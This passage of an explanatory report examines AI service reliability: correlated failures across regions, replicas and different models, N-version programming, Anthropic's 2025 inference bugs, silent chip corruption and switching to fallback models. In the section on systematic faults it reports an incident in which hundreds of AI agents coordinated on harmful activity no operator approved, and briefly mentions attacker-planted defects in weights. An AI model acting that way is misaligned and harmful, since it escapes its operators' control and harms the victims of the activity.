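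Grok's failure affected both the US East and US West versions of SpaceXAI's API. The company hasn't explained how they depend on Memphis, but separate regional versions offer little protection if both need the same site.

Anthropic also has capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would not necessarily stop Claude. The errors affected several models, but not necessarily every request. If Memphis did cause them, the remaining sites lacked either enough suitable chips or a quick enough way to move the traffic. A company that counts Memphis as its spare region could also lose it through the contract, without any equipment failing. In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

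### Suppliers that serve every region

OpenAI had a clearer case of a shared supplier on 23 July 2026. During routine network maintenance, an infrastructure provider's software applied the work to more devices than intended, cutting traffic into and out of one region. ChatGPT, the API and Codex began failing for some users at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic to other regions 65 minutes later, according to OpenAI (2026).

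The supplier had undone the change by about 11:26 a.m. Its automatic defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then switched on in more regions and dropped legitimate traffic. Engineers had the defenses lifted and the network limits raised, and everything was working again by about 2:26 p.m. OpenAI doesn't say what set the defenses off. Rerouted or returning traffic may have looked like an attack, which would explain why the repair included higher limits.

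OpenAI's other regions could help with the first fault but not the second, because they relied on the same supplier's defenses. A second supplier would reduce that risk, but it would add another network to configure and another set of chips and contracts, and OpenAI would still need a way to move traffic between suppliers. OpenAI now plans to extend its regional failover, automate more of the decision to move traffic, and rehearse the loss of a region.

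### A second site that is part of the first

A company may also build a second site because one site can't get enough land or power. Dedicated fiber links Microsoft's Atlanta data center to a sister site in Wisconsin, and the company plans to connect more sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a manager at the company, calls the result "a network of sites supporting that one job". The GPUs at all the sites work in lockstep, so a slow part at one site delays the others.

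A second site makes a job less available if the job needs both. Two sites that are each available 99.9% of the time, like the two power supplies in the earlier example, are both down for about 32 seconds a year. At least one is down for about 17.5 hours a year, which stops a job that needs both. If the job also needs a link between them with the same availability, the total rises to about 26 hours. The Atlanta site also lacks the usual backup power for its GPUs, so a power cut in Georgia could stop a training job in Wisconsin too.

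The extra site could still provide some protection. If each site held complete replicas of the model, as in Meta's experiment with 12 replicas, the surviving site could continue at reduced speed. Each site could also store the other's checkpoints. Microsoft says its network can be used for serving as well as training, but a site running a joint training job would have to stop that job before taking over customers' requests.

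### When the law keeps data at home

Data residency laws and contracts require some information to stay in a particular country or region. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need this, and that part of its new capacity with Amazon will be in Asia and Europe. After the strikes in the Gulf, MongoDB, a database company, urged its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) to move to North America, Europe or Asia Pacific, subject to their residency requirements. A customer whose data had to stay in the UAE could not use any of those regions.

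These rules make spare capacity more expensive. In the example with 900 requests a second, three regions that can cover for one another need capacity for 1,350. If each region's 300 requests must stay in their own country, no region can use another's spare capacity. Giving each country two sites that can each handle the full 300 raises the total to 1,800 and the number of sites from three to six. A provider can instead leave these customers without a backup, or agree beforehand with them and their regulators that requests may cross the border in an emergency.

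### Can a region run alone?

Neighboring electric grids have had to solve a similar problem, since they share power every day but need to survive each other's failures. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, protection equipment disconnected them from France, and the rest of Europe's grid kept running almost undisturbed. Spain then restored power using its black-start plants and its connections with France and Morocco.

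To separate in the same way, an AI region would need its own replicas, login system and routing, a saved copy of its latest settings, and a way to shed load if it had too few GPUs for its own users. The October 2025 outage suggests that restarting deserves as much preparation as separating. American grid operators have to test their black-start units and verify their restoration plans, whereas AWS's engineers had to work out during the outage how to revive their server manager. AWS has since said it will add tests for that recovery.

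Power grids are easier to reconnect than databases. Two islands of a grid can join once their voltage and frequency match, because they have no separate records to reconcile. If two separated regions of a database both accept changes to the same account, they end up with conflicting versions, and someone has to decide which one to keep. The quorum rule avoids this by making the isolated copy refuse changes, which causes an outage for its users. An AI provider could instead let an isolated region keep answering questions but block changes to passwords and payments until the regions reconnect. If a conversation continued in both regions, the provider could store both versions.

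## Do identical copies protect against a fault in the model?

A spare replica or a second region runs the same weights as the machines it replaces, so it protects against a broken machine but not against a fault that training left in the weights.

### Random and systematic faults

When a GPU overheats, one replica stops and the others carry on. Engineers call this a random fault because it affects one unit at a time, for reasons largely unrelated to the others. A systematic fault is a flaw in the design, so every unit of that design has it and shows it under the same conditions. Backup hardware works well because physical wear mostly causes random faults. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that redundancy doesn't automatically work as well for software, which fails because of design mistakes.

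Suppose a model learned the wrong dose for a drug in training. If the data center in Virginia fails and the load balancer sends a patient's question to Oregon, the replica there gives the same wrong dose. The beta-factor for such a fault is close to 1, so extra copies add no protection. A defect that an attacker plants in the weights also reaches every copy. Monitoring systems will probably not detect either fault, because the replicas are healthy and the requests succeed, so the status page can show 100% availability while the service gives wrong answers.

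A systematic fault can affect what models do as well as what they say. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. If one agent in a group of near-identical copies is willing to join in, the others probably are too, so they can't be relied on to stop the attack.

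### Does asking again help?

Unlike ordinary software, a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A retry can therefore correct a mistake even on the same replica. Moving to another replica gives no extra benefit, because its probabilities are practically the same.

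How much a retry helps depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any question, while the second always gets the same 10 questions in 100 wrong. If users ask three times and take the majority answer, the first model's error rate falls to 2.8% and the second's stays at 10%.

Real models are a mixture, and most measurements put them nearer to fixed misconceptions. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject facts, math solutions, programs and answers to trick questions, several times each. They assumed that each vote reflects a hidden score and estimated the correlation between scores, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For repeated votes by one model, the median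 correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority of three such votes made almost no difference.

Forecasting gives a similar result. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent voters. If k voters have an average correlation of ρ (rho), they are worth about

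k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / 7.1). A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

A retry can help more on open-ended math. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked eight open-weight models each question eight times. On 500 math problems, taking the most common answer removed about a quarter of the errors from a single try. Althoubi also tested two models with and without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Reasoning made them wrong less often, but their remaining errors were more alike, so better reasoning seems to remove random slips first. The chance that two wrong answers to the same math problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one.

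Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five answers per question from eight reasoning models on a law school admission test. The extra samples had no meaningful effect. The strongest models had little room to improve because they were already right about 97% to 99% of the time.

Retries are much more useful when something can check the answer. A programmer can run the tests on each attempt and keep the first one that passes, so only one attempt has to be right. Someone who asks about a drug dose usually has no such test and no reason to ask twice. A server crash causes an error that automatically triggers a retry, but a wrong answer doesn't, because it looks like any other answer.

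### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

If identical copies share design faults, the obvious remedy is to build the backup differently, which engineers call design diversity. In N-version programming, the software form of this approach, separate teams write programs from one specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority result. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

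Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program.

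Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Contact between the students can't explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities. The students had independently made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Even unrelated faults could cause failures on the same input, which Brilliant,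 Knight and Leveson (1990) later explained with a formal model. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers make different mistakes on the same ones.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and several former students objected that the experiment tested casual student programming instead of their method. They considered 200 acceptance tests far too few, and the problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

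Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, which was better than the published figures from the critics' earlier experiments. The UCLA team had counted identical faults, but voting fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ, and the team had published no failure rates to test for this. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to write different programs. A NASA-led team then tested 20 programs that teams had written under a process similar to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

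Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but their figures also show that diversity helps. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a vote of three on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in 680,000, roughly 27 times less often than it did. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate 30-fold, from 0.6% to 0.02%.

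The remaining uncertainty matters most where people need extreme reliability. Aviation rules allow at most one critical failure per billion hours of flight, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at that level of reliability.

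Forty years later, AI made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 AI models, using five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, where 115 were expected. Most of the failures came from the same geometric shortcut, which appeared in every language and with several tools.

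Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Groups of three still failed on as many as 419 inputs, because a majority that makes the same mistake wins the vote.

### Are different AI models independent backups?

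A provider could keep a different model as a backup, perhaps from another company. The two would have different weights, but they would probably have been trained on much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. On the second leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the first, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

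Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Backup models may therefore share more errors as companies improve them. Some of this overlap is harmless, because a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key can produce shared errors in any two models.

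Later studies measured how often models are wrong at the same time, which matters more for a backup:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independence predicts less than one.
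- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, 67 of them from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the 2.3% that a model based on the correlation of each pair would predict, and no vote among them can get those problems right.
- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at whether two models would accept the same false claim, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the judgments it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

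Other models are still better backups than copies of the same model. In Li and Hai's tests, the correlation between the hidden scores of open-weight models from different families was about 0.6, compared with nearly 1 for repeated votes by one model. Choosing the models carefully can help somewhat more. Tieman and Markou compared how 38 models write by checking how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together, then picked groups of five whose writing differed most. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of equally capable models.

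### A vote among three models

Suppose three models are each wrong 10% of the time and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

Correlation makes joint errors more common. Gorbett and colleagues give the exact formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors:

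chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each have a 10% error rate, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, that probability is 4.5%. A user who turns to the backup after a wrong answer would then get another wrong answer 45% of the time, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

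Calculating the error rate of a majority vote among three models requires one more assumption, about how often all three fail together. The simplest is that the models give the same answer on a share ρ of the questions and err independently on the rest. The vote is then wrong with probability 0.1ρ + 0.028(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Where researchers measured it | Second model also wrong when the first is | Majority of three wrong |
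|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere, this is the ideal case | 10% | 2.8% |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 45% | 5.6% |
| 0.68 | Copies of one model making forecasts (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 71% | 7.7% |
| 1 | Models that always fail together | 100% | 10% |

These figures are only illustrations, because Kohli's models were wrong about 32% of the time and correlations can change with difficulty. They also depend on the assumption about triple failures, since a correlation of 0.39 between each pair is compatible with a vote that is wrong anywhere from 4.5% to 13.6% of the time. At the upper end, two models often fail together while the third is right, and voting is worse than using one model. Chen makes the general point that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails.

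More voters don't remove the problem. Li and Hai calculate the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of equally accurate and equally correlated models, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor. With models that are each wrong 10% of the time and a correlation of 0.6 between their hidden scores, the majority would still be wrong 4.9% of the time. (Correlations between hidden scores are higher than those between the errors themselves. On Chen's math problems the two figures were 0.78 and 0.53.)

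Real groups also contain weaker models, which can outvote the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one.

### The same defect in every relay

The nearest parallel in a utility is a design defect in one type of equipment. During Britain's power cut of August 2019, a defect in the turbine controllers at the Hornsea wind farm cut almost all of the farm's output at once, whereas a mechanical breakdown in one turbine would hardly have mattered. A defect in a widely used relay could likewise disconnect healthy lines across a region during one storm. Knight and Leveson cite an airplane that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a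 triply redundant system.

A grid has some unplanned protection against shared design faults. Utilities have bought equipment from many makers over several decades, and a gas turbine has few design faults in common with a wind farm or a dam. When Hornsea failed, most of the other power stations kept running. An AI service that runs on one model relies on a single design for all its capacity, and it changes that design every few months.

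An AI provider can distribute a repair more easily than a utility, which may have to send technicians to hundreds of substations. Once the provider has fixed a fault in its weights, it can copy the new file everywhere. But finding a fault takes longer than copying a file, and changing the weights to fix one fault may introduce others.

### What diversity costs

A vote among three similar models costs about three times as much as one answer. At $80,000 a year per server, a company that needs 10,000 servers to answer every question once pays $800 million a year, and a three-way vote would add $1.6 billion. In the example above, the vote halves the error rate at best. Spending the money on one better model may well achieve more. Kohli's panel of nine scored 72.0% on its main task, while its best member alone scored 71.8%, and on two other tasks the best member beat the panel.

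Sending each question only to the model most likely to answer it correctly would be cheaper, but the best of the four selection methods Chen tried achieved only 9% of the possible gain. One method used a language model to choose, and it picked the same model every time.

Running different models also adds work, because engineers have to test, update and secure each one separately, and the models may need different chips. Voting suits questions with short answers. Three essays or programs will rarely match word for word, so another model usually has to compare them, and it can make the same mistakes. Users may also notice when answers come from a different model.

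Keeping another model on standby costs much less, because it answers no questions until the provider needs it. Even the previous version of the same model can help. It probably shares many misconceptions with the new one, but it lacks any fault that the latest training introduced, and the provider already knows how it behaves. The older model protects against a bad release only if someone notices the fault and switches over, and the provider has to keep enough suitable servers for it.

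A second model can also check the first one's answers in the few cases where a mistake would be serious. Engineers have long used diverse programs this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and a persistent difference between them disconnected the system so that the crew could use backup procedures. Swedish railways ran two signaling programs near Gothenburg and turned the lights red when they disagreed. If two models each had an error rate of 10% and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, disagreement would expose 55% of the first model's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

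The other 45% would look like agreement. Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to catch some of these without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method can't catch cases where both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite, which is how a fault in training would usually appear.

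## Is the service the same after a switch to other chips or another model?

A standby is useful only if customers can do the same things with what it supplies. Electric utilities rarely have to worry about this. A pump runs the same on a backup generator as on grid power if the generator's voltage and frequency stay within limits, and a meter can check both in a moment.

No meter can confirm that one AI service is a fair replacement for another, because even the original model doesn't repeat its answers exactly, and two answers with different wording may be equally good. The closest thing to a meter is a test that compares many answers from both services. This test is easiest to pass when the same weights move to other chips, and hardest when a different model takes over.

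### Why the same weights give different answers

Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 three times, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the three 4s first, it gets 12, then 1,012, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions for every word it writes.

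The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software version and even the number of other users. An inference engine processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. In a test of this effect described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an open-weight model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random choice switched off. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

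The lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the chip adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26, although the lab had not tried hard to speed it up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used inference engine. The method makes answers repeatable on one type of chip with one version of the software, but it doesn't make two types of chip give the same answers.

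Compilers add further differences. A compiler translates the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip and may change the precision of some steps to make them run faster. These small differences usually don't matter, but in 2025 one of them helped cause a serious fault at Anthropic.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic aims for the same quality from Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

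The first bug sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming feature that let the model read much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change caused many more to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The load balancer tends to keep a conversation on the same server, so some of these users got worse answers repeatedly.

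The second bug was a faulty setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The third bug involved the TPU compiler. The software picks each of Claude's next tokens from a shortlist of the most probable ones. Anthropic's programs calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the shortlist. Engineers had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and patched around it. On 26 August 2025 they released what they believed was a proper fix and removed the patch, which exposed a different defect in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. That method returned completely wrong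 results for certain batch sizes and model settings, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

| Bug | Where and when it struck | When Anthropic fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 from 5 August. On Amazon's Bedrock service it peaked at 0.18% of requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004% | Fix released on 4 September. It reached Anthropic's own services and Vertex AI by 16 September and was still rolling out on Bedrock when Anthropic published its account |
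| Nonsense text | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September | 2 September |
| Lost tokens | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API. Haiku 3.5 from 26 August, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September, and Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The servers kept answering throughout, so ordinary outage alarms were little help. Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases them to a small group first, but these checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation. The first complaints came in early August, and Anthropic began investigating late that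 month. On 9 September, its status notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test that sends its questions straight to a healthy server can't detect faulty routing. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of a program. Such a test could have caught the token bug only if it had used the right batch sizes. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Using several kinds limited the damage, because two of the bugs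 affected only TPU servers, but it also gave engineers more combinations to check.

Other companies' software has similar faults. *Ekka* (2026) collects 90 silent errors in two popular open-source inference engines, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. Twenty of them were still open.

### Chips that return wrong numbers

A defective chip sometimes returns wrong numbers without any alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar estimate for Google's chips, with a range of 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms. When Google checked training work on AI accelerators it knew to be defective, the median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days for each defective chip.

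A company with 10,000 eight-GPU servers would have about 80 defective chips. At the median error rate, they would produce fewer than two wrong outputs a day in total, which is negligible compared with the mistakes the model makes anyway. Some defective chips are far worse than the median, though. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance by repeating the calculations that had exposed them. Some gave a wrong result every time, others about once in 100 million tries. One of the worst chips could spoil every answer that passed through it, and the load balancer would keep sending it requests because the replies arrived on time.

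Training runs in lockstep, so one bad chip can affect the whole job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Most incidents escaped the usual software alarms, which look for infinite or undefined values. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In its simulation of an Nvidia GPU with deliberate faults, only 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or undefined, about half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

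Testing chips before installation isn't enough. At Google, tests in the days before servers went into use found only 12% of the defective machines on one platform. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. They traced 40% of their cases to around a year after installation and blame wear from heavy use. Mitra and colleagues mainly blame manufacturing defects that factory tests miss. Either way, owners have to keep testing after installation. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and also runs very short tests alongside normal work.

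Replicas do help against this kind of fault, because the weights are sound and only one chip is bad. A service can repeat a request on another replica and compare the results, provided that healthy replicas give identical results. Zheng and colleagues found that making training exactly repeatable changed its speed by less than 0.01%. Thinking Machines Lab's speed test suggests that the slowdown could be larger for serving. Repeating one request in 100 would add about 1% more computing, and a chip that spoiled every answer would typically show up within a few hundred requests.

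### When another model answers

If no replica of the intended model is available, a provider can send requests to a fallback model, which may be an older version, a smaller model or a competitor's model. Customers can do this themselves by keeping accounts with two AI companies. If outages at Anthropic and OpenAI were independent, their APIs would be down together for less than a minute a year at the availability they publish. The true figure is probably higher, since Claude and ChatGPT had overlapping errors for about half an hour on one morning in September 2026.

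Software written around one model may not work with another. A program may depend on answers in an exact format, on the way the model calls tools, or on the model's ability to read documents that are too long for the fallback. Customers' prompts, or written instructions to the model, also need adjusting. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from April 2026. While preparing Claude Code for a new model, Opus 4.7, engineers added a line to its standing instructions to keep answers short. Weeks of internal tests showed no harm, but after the release, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both the new model and its predecessor. If a company needs this long to find a bad instruction for its own model, a customer who switches models during an outage can't assume that old prompts will work.

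Switching halfway through a task is harder still. A separate Claude Code bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. A competitor's model taking over midway would have much the same trouble, because it usually can't read the first model's hidden reasoning.

A fallback may also behave differently where safety matters. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional distress five times on each of three OpenAI models and had a language model score each of the 2,100 replies out of 10.

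| What the scores measured | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The newer models' empathy scores were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4o's. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. The gaps were larger in some individual conversations than in the averages. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In one about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. The study used scripts instead of real users, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller relative of the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o. Still, the results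 show that a newer model isn't automatically a safe substitute for an older one.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was two models, with a router that chose between them for each question, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Thousands of users protested within hours, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that he also promised ChatGPT would show which model was answering. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, even though GPT-5 performed better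 overall.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Lai found that much of the anger was about losing the choice of model. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users minded. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,000 posts, in which people also complained about short notice, the pace of the change and the lack of a ready replacement.

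OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that complaints about its first withdrawal had led to a warmer style in newer models. Some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). API customers could keep using GPT-4o (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

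OpenAI meant these changes to be permanent. Users would probably object less to a fallback that lasted an hour, particularly if the service told them about it and the alternative was an error message. But the protest shows that users can care about qualities that a company's own tests don't measure. The 0.1% figure doesn't show whether the models were interchangeable, since many people use the default.

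### How many answers does a test need?

Suppose the usual model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a provider wants to know whether the fallback is two points worse. The standard formula for the number of answers to grade from each model is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 comes from the usual choice of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in accuracy. With accuracies of 90% and 88%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,840 answers from each model.

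The test needs fewer answers if both models take the same questions, because neither can then get an easier set by chance. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. The table uses a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured across nine models.

| Fall from 90% accuracy | Answers per model, different questions | Answers per model, same questions |
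|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,700 | 9,000 |
| 2 points | 3,840 | 2,350 |
| 5 points | 680 | 430 |
| 10 points | 200 | 130 |

A person grading one answer a minute would need about 64 hours to get through 3,840 answers from one model. Many outages last only an hour or two, so the provider has to test the fallback in advance, and again whenever either model changes.

A small test can find no statistically significant difference between two models without showing that they are equivalent. If the usual model gets 180 of 200 questions right and the fallback gets 176 of another 200, the difference isn't significant, but the fallback's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from eight points lower to four points higher. To show equivalence, the provider has to choose an acceptable loss beforehand and collect enough answers to rule out a larger one. If both models are really 90% accurate, ruling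 out a two-point loss takes about 2,800 different questions for each.

An average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server at Anthropic was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that would take more than half a million graded answers on each side of the comparison. In the worst hour, when it affected 16% of requests, about 1,600 per side would have been enough.

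Checking whether a service is running the right model takes much less work. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a commercial service's answers with those of a reference copy and calculates whether both sets could come from the same model. It audited 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), about a third of those services did not match the weights Meta had published. The 2026 paper proposes a check that takes even less work. Language models favor certain numbers when asked to pick one at random, so a model's one-word answers can identify it.

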